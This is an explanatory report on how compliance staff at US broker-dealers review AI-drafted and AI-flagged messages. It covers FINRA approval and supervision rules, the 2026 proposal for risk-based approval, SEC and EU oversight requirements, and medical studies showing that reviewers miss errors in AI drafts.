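# Human review of AI-written and AI-flagged communications in regulated firms: what compliance teams can verify

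## Who reviews what a regulated firm writes, and where AI enters

A regulated firm is a business whose communications fall under legal rules on content, supervision and recordkeeping. Banks, insurers and investment advisers all fit that description to some degree. US broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and on their own account, work under some of the most detailed of these rules. They answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization that writes rules for its member firms and inspects them. Sokobin (2026), in *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*, counted 3,184 member firms in 2025 and 639,723 registered representatives, the licensed staff who deal with customers. Of the firms, 2,832 are small and 155 are large, so a compliance department may be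 a large team of analysts or one person with other duties.

Regulators care about these firms' messages partly because a customer may move savings based on a broker's claim about a fund, and usually can't check that claim. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) restates that every communication must be fair and balanced and may not contain false, exaggerated, promissory or misleading statements. An unremarkable message can also reveal misconduct that happened elsewhere. A law firm's alert in the National Law Review lists what internal reviews have tended to find over two decades, including improper loans from customers, excessive trading to earn commissions, unapproved outside businesses and unreported customer complaints. Much of this misconduct leaves traces in email and chat.

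### Who does the reading

The adviser, formally a registered representative, writes to the client. A principal, who is qualified and registered to supervise, oversees the adviser and, when a communication needs approval, gives it. FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* defines principals broadly as people actively engaged in managing the firm's securities business, including chief executives and branch managers.

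Surveillance analysts do much of the daily reading, working through the messages that a monitoring system selects. Under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, a principal may delegate parts of the review to unregistered staff but remains ultimately responsible for it. The person responsible for a review is therefore often not the person who read the messages.

An internal auditor, or someone doing that job under another title, assesses whether the whole arrangement works. According to FINRA's *Supervision*, a summary of three rules, the firm must test and verify its supervisory procedures at least once a year, and it may use samples to do so. A designated principal must report the results to senior management. The chief executive then certifies each year that the firm has processes to maintain, review and test its compliance policies, but this certification does not cover any particular message.

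Last comes the outside examiner. FINRA inspects about 1,000 firms a year, writes Reese, in *Strengthening Our Exam Program Through Innovation and Transparency*, and it now visits certain lower-risk firms every six years where the longest interval used to be four. An examiner may therefore meet a message years after an analyst closed it, with only the firm's records to show what the analyst saw and thought. The SEC sends examiners too. Their priorities for fiscal 2027, released in October 2026, include whether firms' use of AI fits their existing supervisory frameworks, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. (The SEC now writes "Super Intelligence" where nearly everyone else writes AI, which is worth knowing before searching its documents.)

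### Approving a message, and searching for misconduct

These people do two jobs that outsiders tend to run together.

One job is to approve communications before use. FINRA Rule 2210 generally requires a principal to approve a written communication before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. The principal can read the whole finished text to decide whether it meets the standard, but may need outside knowledge to notice a wrong figure or a missing risk.

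FINRA's filing reviews offer some evidence of how well approval works. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, whose staff review them after a qualified principal has approved them. From 2023 to 2025, staff reviewed 172,898 communications filed after first use and found 10 percent noncompliant. Of another 4,501 filed before first use, they found 24 percent noncompliant. New firms account for most of the difference. In their first year of filing, 889 of their 1,295 communications failed, which is roughly four-fifths of all failures in the pre-use group. I would not read these as error rates for approval in general, because the filings come from 593 firms and from categories FINRA chose to review, and a staff member's view of what is "fair and balanced" is a second judgment on the same text, not a measurement. They do show that FINRA staff rejected at least one in ten of these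 communications after a principal had approved them.

The other job is surveillance, which means searching messages that people have already sent. It covers correspondence, meaning written messages to 25 or fewer retail customers, and internal messages among staff. A firm can rarely read all of these. Under FINRA Rule 3110, it must always review messages on certain subjects and can decide by risk how much else to review. The analyst is looking for rare messages among many ordinary ones, sometimes written by people who don't want them found. Unlike a principal reviewing an advertisement, the analyst sees only what an earlier step selected.

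For a long time, that earlier step used a list of words. According to Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014), FINRA's 2014 guidance accepted "lexicon-based" screening of email and held each supervisor responsible for deficiencies in the criteria. Automated selection and the principle that a human is responsible for what it misses both predate the current wave of AI.

### AI as the writer and as the source of flags

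The best public account of how firms use generative AI (systems that produce text or other content on request) comes from the regulator, FINRA. In July 2025 it published a list of 14 types of use it had observed among its members (FINRA, 2025). Several directly involve messages. "Content Generation & Drafting" covers documents, reports and marketing materials. "Conversational AI & Question Answering" covers chatbots, virtual assistants and voice interfaces. "Classification & Categorization" means sorting and labeling documents or transactions into set groups, as when a surveillance system marks an email as a possible complaint. Sentiment analysis, translation, personalization, pattern recognition and workflow automation can each be used in writing or screening. The remaining types are coding, database queries, synthetic data, data transformation, financial modeling and summarization, which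 is the most common of the 14.

That ranking appears in *GenAI*, a section of FINRA's December 2025 oversight report. The top use, listed as "Summarization and Information Extraction", covers condensing long texts and extracting names, relationships or key facts. This use may be riskier in a review queue than it sounds. If an analyst reads a summary of a forty-message thread and the summary leaves out the one bad sentence, the software has in effect cleared the thread.

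The list is limited as evidence because FINRA ranks only the top use and doesn't give the share of firms for any use. FINRA's report a year earlier named just three uses, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), and the increase to 14 surely reflects finer categories as well as real growth. In July 2026 FINRA was still asking its members how they use AI to generate, supervise, review or approve communications.

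AI first enters the approval process when an adviser uses a firm-approved tool to draft a communication, such as a newsletter, and submits it with or without edits. FINRA holds the firm responsible for its communications whether a human or AI generated them, but it concedes that the speed and volume of AI-generated text make prior approval harder to apply. The adviser also may not know where a figure in the draft came from, so the principal may be unable to use the easiest check, asking the author.

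Chatbots make review harder still, because a principal has no time to read a reply while the customer waits for it. These replies may count as correspondence, institutional communications or retail communications, depending on who receives them. It is unclear how common they are. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that many wealth and advisory firms have kept generative AI to internal tasks such as document summaries and policy lookups, while conversational agents that deal with staff or clients are beginning to appear. Some AI writing also happens where the firm can't see it. The National Law Review alert warns of employees who use personal accounts with public chatbots to produce customer materials, or who let a tool answer customer emails on its own. Those emails may include complaints that the employee has no authority to answer alone.

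In surveillance, an AI model scores each message and flags some for an analyst, often with a reason attached. FINRA accepts generative AI tools as part of a supervisory system if firms vet, test and monitor them. The same kind of model can also screen drafts before a principal sees them, so surveillance and pre-use review are starting to overlap. Some in the industry have told FINRA that mandatory approval by a principal fits poorly with extensive use of AI to review and approve communications. In July 2026 FINRA proposed to let firms decide, based on risk, which retail communications need a principal's approval before use.

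FINRA uses these tools too. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* quotes FINRA's technology chief, Steve Randich, on AI that inspects advertising videos on firms' websites and summarizes complaints, and Reese describes plans for a tool to speed up the analysis of firms' written procedures. One model could draft an advertisement, a second could screen it inside the firm and a third could check it at FINRA, with a person named on the record at each stage. Randich says firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", which seems right as a statement of law. It is harder to say whether a person can still meet those obligations by reading, and the answer depends a good deal on what the software shows that person.

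### What a flag tells the reviewer

A flag is an automated system's decision to send a message to a human reviewer. An explanation is whatever the system shows the reviewer to justify the flag: a matched word, highlighted text, a score or a written reason.

Three quantities describe how well the flagging works. Prevalence is the share of all messages that break a rule, precision is the share of flagged messages that break a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the system flags. Suppose a firm's staff send 10,000 messages in a day and 20 of them break a rule, so prevalence is 0.2 percent. If the system flags 100 messages and 10 of those are violations, precision is 10 percent. Recall is 50 percent, because the other 10 violations are among the 9,900 messages that nobody has been prompted to open. An analyst who carefully reviews the queue of flagged messages can estimate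 precision from it, but not recall.

An explanation of a model's output is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the output depended on, and *plausible* if a human reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

In everyday life, people often give a plausible reason for a decision that isn't the actual reason. Suppose a teacher gives an essay a low mark and correctly writes in the margin that the argument is thin. A colleague who reads the essay agrees. But this teacher marks down every essay in untidy handwriting, and would have given the same essay a good mark if the student had typed it. The thin argument is therefore not why the mark was low. To discover this, someone would have to change the handwriting and see whether the mark changed, because reading the comment more carefully wouldn't reveal it.

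A system flags an email and highlights the word "guaranteed". A compliance analyst sees that the adviser was describing an annuity with a guaranteed minimum payment, decides that the wording is legitimate, and closes the flag. But if the model's score really came from a later line, in which the adviser asks the client to continue the conversation on a personal phone, the analyst has left the actual reason for the flag unexamined. The opposite mismatch also occurs, where the stated reason is accurate but looks silly. A system might correctly report that it flagged a message because of the sender's email signature, and reviewers would learn something useful about the system from that.

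Securities firms are a natural place to study this kind of review because their rules specify in detail who must review what and what evidence firms must keep. Other regulators are less specific. For example, Dechert (2026) describes the UK Financial Conduct Authority's AI guidance for financial firms as giving examples of good and poor practice without setting prescriptive requirements. Finance lacks experiments on the reviewers themselves. The nearest substitute comes from medicine, where clinicians also judge cases while seeing an AI system's finding and sometimes its stated reason.

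The person reading the queue most needs to know whether the explanation beside a flag shows what the model's output depended on or is only plausible, and whether a reviewer's signature can certify that the message complies or only that somebody looked at it.

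## What the rules require a person to approve

FINRA's rules require a named person to approve only some of a broker-dealer's written communications. The firm must run a supervisory system for the rest, but people at the firm might never read a particular message. Rule 2210 determines which messages need approval and sets standards for all messages, while Rule 3110 governs the supervisory system. Under both rules, what a person must do depends mainly on who receives the message and what it promotes, and hardly at all on whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

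### Which messages need a principal

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts written communications into three classes by audience. Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days, and retail communications go to more than 25. Institutional communications go only to institutional investors, who include government bodies, other member firms and employee benefit plans with at least 100 participants. Everyone else is a retail investor, with or without an account, so a stranger reading the firm's website counts toward the 25. A firm can't treat a message as institutional if it has reason to believe that the recipient will pass any of it on to a retail investor.

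A principal must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. For institutional communications, the firm writes its own procedures for review by a principal. It may send some without review if it trains its staff and checks that they follow the procedures. Rule 3110 covers correspondence.

The approval requirement has several exceptions. A firm may reuse another firm's communication without fresh approval if FINRA has reviewed it and found it apparently consistent with the standards, and nobody has materially changed it. For certain research, a specially qualified supervisory analyst can approve in the principal's place. Two other exceptions, which matter more for AI, cover posts on an "online interactive electronic forum", such as replies in a social media thread, and communications that make no recommendation and don't promote the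 firm's products or services. The firm supervises both as it would correspondence. For example, a broker can publish a plain explanation of compound interest to a million readers without a principal's prior approval, though advertising a fund to 26 people requires it.

Rule 2210 doesn't define "approve". It doesn't require the principal to check figures against a source or ask how the author produced the text, and the record of the approval itself needs only a name and a date. The firm must keep information about the source of any statistical table or chart, but this requirement doesn't cover numbers in ordinary sentences.

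### What the approver has to judge

The content standards apply to all three classes of communication. A communication must be fair and balanced and give the reader a sound basis for evaluating the facts about an investment. It may not leave out a material fact if the omission would mislead. It must balance potential benefits against risks, and the writer must consider what the intended audience will understand. Information may go in a footnote only if this doesn't hinder an investor's understanding.

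A principal can catch some violations by reading the draft. If it calls an investment's returns tax-free when the investor will owe tax on withdrawal, it breaks the rule, and a principal who knows the product will see that at once. Omissions are much harder to catch by reading, because the principal has to know what a complete account would have contained. This is also true of comparisons, since a retail communication that compares two investments must disclose every material difference between them, including costs, liquidity and guarantees. If a draft compares a fund with a bank deposit and never mentions deposit insurance, the principal will notice only by already knowing that it should be there.

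The ban on projecting performance has been one of the easier standards to apply because a principal could strike out most forecasts on sight. On October 15, 2026, the SEC approved an amendment that will allow projections and targeted returns under certain conditions. According to Mayer Brown's *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026), a firm will need procedures to keep projections relevant to the audience's likely finances and objectives, and it will have to disclose the assumptions and risks and keep records of the projection's source. FINRA has not yet set a starting date. National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns* says that a firm should evaluate the source of a projection but need not independently verify every assumption. A principal may therefore approve a forecast that relies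 on unverified inputs.

Commenters disagreed about the amendment. In *Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 2210*, SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, welcomed the new exception and argued that investors make better comparisons when they can see properly prepared projections. PIABA, a bar association whose members represent investors in arbitration, opposed the change because it considers projections of future returns inherently misleading in most circumstances. FindKnowDo's *NASAA Calls for Stronger Investor Protections in FINRA Communications Rule Proposal* reports that the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state regulators, would not support the change unless the rule text included stronger safeguards for retail investors.

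### One chatbot reply under four treatments

Suppose someone asks a broker's chatbot about a bond fund, and it replies that the fund has paid steady income for ten years and suits many cautious savers. The firm's duty depends on facts outside the reply, as the first three rows of this table show. In the last row, the content of the reply changes instead.

| Who receives the reply | Class | What Rule 2210 requires |
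|---|---|---|
| One retail investor | Correspondence | Supervision under Rule 3110, with no approval beforehand |
| The trustees of a pension plan with 500 participants | Institutional communication | Review under the firm's own written procedures |
| More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | Retail communication | A principal's approval before first use |
| The same retail investors, but the reply only explains what a bond fund is | Retail communication | Supervision as for correspondence |

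Suppose 30 retail investors ask about the fund in the same month, and the chatbot gives each of them much the same answer in different words. The rule classifies a communication by how many people receive it, but has no test for when two differently worded replies are the same communication. If the firm treats the replies as 30 pieces of correspondence, no principal has to approve them in advance. But if it treats them as one retail communication, a principal should have approved the text before the first investor saw it, even though nobody could have known then that 29 more would ask.

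A firm can avoid the problem by limiting the chatbot to a fixed set of answers that a principal has approved. It could also bar the chatbot from discussing products, though customers will still ask about them. Both options make a generative chatbot much less useful.

### A system that is "reasonably designed"

Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. Because this standard applies to the system's design, a firm with a well-planned review may still meet it when the review misses a misleading email that violates Rule 2210. A firm that reviews nothing breaks Rule 3110 even if every email it sends is accurate.

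Under the rule's supplementary material, a reviewer who merely opens a message has not sufficiently reviewed it. The material doesn't specify how much reading is enough. This omission matters more when software has already highlighted a sentence or summarized the thread.

FINRA applied the same standard to generative AI in Regulatory Notice 24-09, published in June 2024. It reminded firms that the rules are technologically neutral and that a supervisory system must fit the firm's business. In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA suggested that firms relying on generative AI for supervision consider covering the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy in their procedures. It also suggested they consider logging prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. No specific AI rule requires these steps,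 but a firm that takes none of them would struggle to defend its system as reasonably designed.

### The proposal to end mandatory approval

FINRA (2026) proposed in Regulatory Notice 26-14, published on July 9, to stop requiring a principal to approve every retail communication not covered by an exception. In *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026), Mayer Brown calls the proposal one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernize how broker-dealers review and supervise communications.

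Each firm would instead write procedures that determine which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to suit the firm's business, size and structure, and their design would have to be reasonable for ensuring that communications meet the content standards. FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider, and the list is not exhaustive:

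1. How complex the product or service is, and how well the firm or the individual knows it.
2. The qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including people whom the firm paid to help or who endorsed the content.
3. Whether the communication makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's own products or services.
4. Whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another third party.
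5. Whether it appears to target a specific audience or individual.
6. Whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons.
7. The medium and the method of distribution.
8. Any history of problems that the firm or a regulator has found with particular products, services or methods.

If a firm's procedures let some retail communications go out without prior review, the firm would also have to train its staff in those procedures and document the training. It would have to conduct surveillance and follow up to make sure that staff carry out the procedures, keep evidence that it had done all this, and give FINRA that evidence on request. These duties closely follow the existing standard for institutional communications, although retail investors are generally less able to spot a misleading claim.

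Some current rules would remain. A principal or supervisory analyst would still review retail research reports before use, and a principal would still approve anything the firm files with FINRA. The content standards would not change, and a firm could still require approval for everything if it found that cheaper or safer. FINRA would drop the separate treatment of interactive forums because static and interactive posts have become harder to tell apart. For example, a social media post that only its author can edit may still draw live comments from hundreds of people.

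FINRA gives two reasons why AI makes supervision harder. The first is that firms can't easily tell which supervisory standard applies to AI output, as the chatbot example shows, because the answer depends on how widely the text is distributed and whether it promotes anything. The second is that the speed and volume of AI output make this problem worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, a principal who spends six minutes on each draft can approve 80 in an eight-hour day, but a model can write 80 in those six minutes.

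None of the eight factors is whether AI wrote the communication. The closest is the preparer's qualifications, and FINRA suggests that for AI-generated text a firm may look at the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool. A principal now approves a particular text, but under the proposal might instead approve a rule that monthly market summaries from a certain tool may go to clients without anyone at the firm reading them first. The firm could then truthfully certify that it had followed its procedures, but not that a person had found a given summary fair and balanced.

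Sorting communications by risk is also difficult in practice, because someone or something must first examine a draft to learn whether it contains a recommendation or performance data. Practitioners who support the proposal have asked FINRA whether a firm must review every item to categorize it or may rely on sampling. Many firms will probably use software to sort their communications. Pre-use approval would then work much as surveillance does now, with a person reviewing only what a model has selected.

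### What the filing data can support

FINRA expects no "material loss of investor protections", though it concedes that oversight of some communications may decrease. Its main statistical evidence comes from filings from 2023 to 2025. The failure rate was 24 percent for communications filed before first use and 10 percent for those filed after.

FINRA's rules determine which kinds of communications firms must file, so the filings aren't a random sample of what firms write. About 150,000 of them are investment company communications, such as mutual fund advertisements. The average firm filed 299 communications and the median firm filed eight, so a small number of firms dominate the totals. Firms also knew that FINRA would read the filings, which presumably made them more careful. And because FINRA counts both technical and substantive violations as noncompliance, a missing disclosure counts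 the same as a false claim about returns.

The 24 percent figure averages groups with very different failure rates. Besides the 889 failures from new firms, it includes 176 failures among the 1,315 communications that present an investment company's self-published rankings or comparisons. If these two groups don't overlap, the remaining 1,891 filings include at most about 40 failures, or 2 percent.

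FINRA wants firms to file the ranking communications within ten business days after first use instead of waiting for its review. It describes the risk as low, partly because only 13 percent of them failed, compared with 24 percent of all pre-use filings. But new firms raise the 24 percent figure. A better comparison is with the investment company communications that firms already file after use, just under 10 percent of which failed. The ranking communications failed about 1.4 times as often as this group, which they would join. FINRA's staff took 15 business days on average to review a post-use filing in 2025, so a misleading ranking could circulate for about five weeks before the firm heard from them.

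The data offer little evidence for or against mandatory approval. A principal had approved every filed communication, so the data can't show what would happen without approval, and FINRA doesn't separate AI-written filings from the rest. The new firms' 69 percent failure rate suggests that a principal's approval is less reliable at a firm with little experience of the rules, which is a reason for caution about letting such firms choose their own approval categories. FINRA's proposal would partly address this by starting the first-year filing period with a new firm's first filing. The period now starts when membership takes effect, and new firms take 111 business days on average to file anything after that.

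### Supporters and critics

Before FINRA made this proposal, several large firms and trade groups had urged it to modernize its rules. FINRA cites letters from Robinhood, Fidelity Investments, SIFMA and others, and reports that commenters wanted rules closer to those for investment advisers and clearer guidance on new kinds of communication.

Supporters argue that reviewing every message equally wastes attention. Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal, writes that firms should be free to put review time where it protects investors most, and he points to the growing volume of digital and technology-assisted content. This is reasonable, since a principal who has to approve hundreds of routine posts may have less patience left for the one that promotes a complex product. But the benefit depends on firms spending the time they save on riskier communications, which the proposal doesn't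 require.

ICFDT (2026), an organization that issues credentials to derivatives professionals, supports the proposal but argues that firms can't apply the factor on preparers' qualifications as FINRA wrote it. A supervisor can look up whether a paid contributor is registered, but otherwise has only the contributor's own claims and a personal impression, neither of which would persuade an examiner. ICFDT predicts that firms will copy the factor into their manuals and then ignore it. It proposes giving more weight to qualifications that a third party can confirm and withdraw. For AI-generated text, it wants the factor to apply to the person who validated the text or supervised its validation, and firms to record that person's name.

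ICFDT sells such qualifications, as its letter discloses. Its diagnosis is still useful, but it omits correction records. A firm that has reviewed an adviser's drafts for years can count how many needed correction, and it can do the same for an AI tool. For AI output, an examiner would probably learn more from that record than from the validator's certificate, since a well-qualified person can still approve a text after a glance.

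State regulators are the main opponents. *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026) reported on September 14 that a coalition of them had urged FINRA to monitor more closely how broker-dealers use social media and AI to reach the public. NASAA (2025) took a similar position a year earlier, when it asked FINRA to keep any modernization narrow, targeted and protective of investors. The two sides disagree mostly about who should bear the risk of a mistake. Mandatory approval takes up firms' time on every communication, including harmless ones. Under risk-based review, some investors will read misleading messages that a principal might have stopped, and the firm will correct them later if its surveillance catches them.

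The comment period closed on September 11, 2026. FINRA must file a rule with the SEC and get the SEC's approval before the change can take effect. That stage took almost eight months for the amendment on projections. In the meantime, principals must still approve retail communications.

### What SEC examiners will look for

On October 23, the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal 2027, which include broker-dealer supervision and emerging technologies, among them "super intelligence," the SEC's new term for AI. Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* that the term comes from an executive order of September 29. According to National Law Review, the new name does not create a new legal standard.

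Examiners will review how firms monitor the AI they use in fraud detection, back-office work, trading, and compliance with anti-money-laundering and best-interest rules, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026). The list doesn't mention the review of staff messages, but the SEC describes its priorities as non-exhaustive, and a tool that screens email is part of a firm's supervision.

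Examiners will also compare what firms tell investors about AI with how their tools operate. A firm that advertises "human review of all AI content" should expect examiners to ask what its reviewers do. If reviewers read only one message in fifty, or only those a model flags, the statement is false even if the firm has met every supervisory duty.

The SEC plans to use more AI in its own examinations. Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026) says that the agency has given no list of tools or timetable, but that examiners with better tools may find more. Firms have long been able to assume that an examiner would read only a small part of their archive. If software can search all of it, an examiner could find violations among messages that the firm's own system never flagged.

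### Human review in European and British law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit about what the human overseer must be able to do. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. FINRA's rules have no equivalent requirement about interpreting output. Reviewers can hardly interpret a surveillance tool's output correctly if the tool displays convincing reasons that had nothing to do with its score.

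It is less clear whether Article 14 covers message surveillance. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behavior of workers. A system that scans advisers' emails for misconduct seems to fit that description. A firm could argue that the system is meant to detect breaches of financial law and that a person evaluates the employee afterwards. It could also cite an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. But the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles individuals. A firm would therefore have trouble claiming it for a tool that builds up a risk score for each adviser, but would have a better case for one that scores each message separately.

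Under Article 50 of the Act, anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This duty might cover a bank's published commentary on interest rates, but it would not cover an email to one client. Disclosure isn't required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so even a quick read could be enough. A separate provision for chatbots requires that people know they are dealing with AI unless it's obvious.

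The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 50 and for the high-risk duties that could apply to surveillance. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying those high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for employment uses. A firm planning around Article 14 should check the amended text for the date that applies to it.

In Britain, section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 generally bars a business without authorization from inviting people to invest unless an authorized firm has approved the content of the invitation. Since February 2024, most firms that approve promotions for others have also needed specific permission from the Financial Conduct Authority. The approving firm must confirm that the promotion complies with the authority's rules and, for as long as the promotion is in use, must withdraw its approval if it learns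 that the promotion no longer complies.

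## What human readers catch in AI-written drafts

Suppose a client asks an adviser where to put some savings, and the adviser's AI tool drafts this reply: "The Harbor Income Fund has paid 5.2 percent a year since 2016, about twice what your savings account pays. Since you retire in the spring, its steady income should suit you well. Past performance does not guarantee future results." The firm chooses to have someone review such replies before they go out. The reviewer must check the facts and disclosures, judge whether the reply is balanced, and notice what is missing. The draft itself helps only partly with each of these tasks.

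| Task | What the draft alone shows | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Check facts | Whether the statements contradict each other | The fund's performance record, and the client file for the savings rate and retirement date |
| Check disclosures | That the usual sentence about past performance is there | The type of product and audience, which determine what else the firm must disclose |
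| Judge balance | That the reply compares a fund with a savings account and mentions no risk of loss | How risky the fund is and how much this client can afford to lose |
| Notice omissions | Very little | The client's original question, and the fund's fees and withdrawal terms |

The prompt (the instructions and material the adviser gave the tool) helps the reader trace where a statement came from. If the retirement date appears in the prompt, the adviser supplied it and can explain it. Otherwise, the model may have invented it. FINRA has suggested that firms consider logging prompts, but a log won't help a reader who sees only the finished draft.

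Edits to medical notes suggest how much correction depends on knowledge from outside the draft. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI-drafted notes from 200 medical visits with the versions that clinicians finalized. Of 713 edited passages, 40 percent had changes to tests, procedures or orders, 30 percent to symptoms and 27 percent to medication. Only 7 percent had changes to language style. In one example, a clinician changed "cramping" to "cramping at night". Nothing in the draft suggests that a detail is missing, and the clinician knew it only from the visit. A principal who has never met the client couldn't make most corrections of this kind. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how many errors they overlooked.

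### Doctors reviewing drafts with errors in them

Most of the medical experiments used in place of tests of compliance staff involve online patient portals. Patients write to their doctors, software drafts a reply, and the doctor edits it or sends it unchanged.

In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 practicing primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four: a typo in a medication's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that blamed a stomach bug when a child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. At least 65 percent of the doctors missed each error. Between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts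 unedited, and only one doctor caught all four errors.

Doctors could catch the typo by reading the draft, but they had to know the current guidance to see that the vaccination advice was wrong. To catch the other two errors, they had to go back to the patient's message and notice that the draft left out the most dangerous explanation of the symptoms. Fifteen of the 20 doctors missed the ketoacidosis, and at least 13 missed the typo, so they overlooked even an error they could have caught from the draft alone. Afterward, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use.

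These percentages are rough because the simulation included only 20 doctors. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate among similar doctors could plausibly be between about 43 and 82 percent. Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the simulation doesn't measure how many of the same problems they would have missed when writing their own replies.

In *Editing with AI*, an experiment at an Indian eye hospital, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, and telling the model what to change. When editing directly, the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, or 23.6 percent. They made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but added new content only 14 times. This is consistent with readers noticing unwanted text more easily than missing text, though the drafts were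 also long and the surgeons wanted them shorter.

When surgeons could edit AI drafts directly, they spent an average of 28 seconds per answer, compared with 52 seconds when writing from scratch. But the drafts they changed took 50 seconds each, so nearly all the time saved came from the drafts they left unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each. That is enough time to read a 350-character draft once, with little left for looking anything up.

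Even so, other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the AI-assisted answers more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the answers written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch and 7 of the directly edited drafts as harmful. The answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, a quarter of the drafts' length, which must have lowered their completeness scores. Still, a low edit rate on its own doesn't prove careless review, because the reviewer may be passing good work.

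### What happens in ordinary practice

Doctors at work rely on drafts much less than one might expect from the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots made little use of drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. In a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the draft 58 percent of the time, but only about a quarter of all sent messages kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that in a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, drafts often lacked clinical context and doctors had to edit them.

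One likely reason for the difference is that practicing doctors can ignore the draft and write their own reply, often about a patient they already know. Participants in the simulation had to review drafts about fictitious patients. A principal's position is closer to that of the participants.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined 1,570 drafts from Stanford, of which clinicians used 132. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each and the discarded ones 0.69, so clinicians were apparently filtering out bad drafts. They were good at avoiding obvious faults, such as a wrong name or an incomplete answer. But some subtler errors, including failures to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used than in those they discarded.

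The evidence for this second finding is weak. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so increases of about one percentage point depend on a few cases. A language model labeled the errors, and when a physician checked 100 of its results, their labels matched exactly in only half the messages. The model was especially poor at detecting breaches of local procedures, which staff often know but have not written down. The labels also describe the drafts, so the clinicians may have corrected some of these errors before sending the messages.

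Reviewers also differ widely in how much they edit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot of software that drafts notes from recorded visits, the average share of text that physicians changed ranged from 1.9 percent for one physician to 69.3 percent for another. The pilot's overall edit rate therefore does not show how carefully any one physician was reading. Self-reports also suggest that checking is incomplete. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, and 56 regular users of generative AI said they checked 70 percent of its outputs line by line. Nearly two-thirds had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, although the correlation was modest (−0.31).

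### Anchoring on the draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or wording one sees. One of the Indian surgeons described a draft that told patients they could wash their hair one week after surgery. The surgeon would have said two weeks, but left the draft alone because it was "not completely wrong". Other surgeons reported the same habit, and one worried that the drafts were changing how they thought.

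A principal could easily approve the Harbor fund reply even though she would never have written that the fund "should suit you well". The phrase is common, and she can imagine a client for whom it is true. She only has to find it tolerable to approve it, but if she had written the reply herself, she would have had to decide what she believed about the fund and the client.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound because it relies on surgeons' self-reports. Different surgeons answered the same question in each condition, so the experiment didn't compare one person's judgment with and without a draft. A direct test would have reviewers write down their own view before seeing the draft, then measure how far they moved toward the draft's view.

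Readers may be especially likely to accept AI text because it reads so well, as people often say. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that the studies it identified had not tested directly. A direct test would have to put the same error into polished and clumsy versions of a draft. Fluency does remove one warning sign, since careless human writers often make spelling mistakes along with factual ones.

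### Missing errors because most drafts are fine

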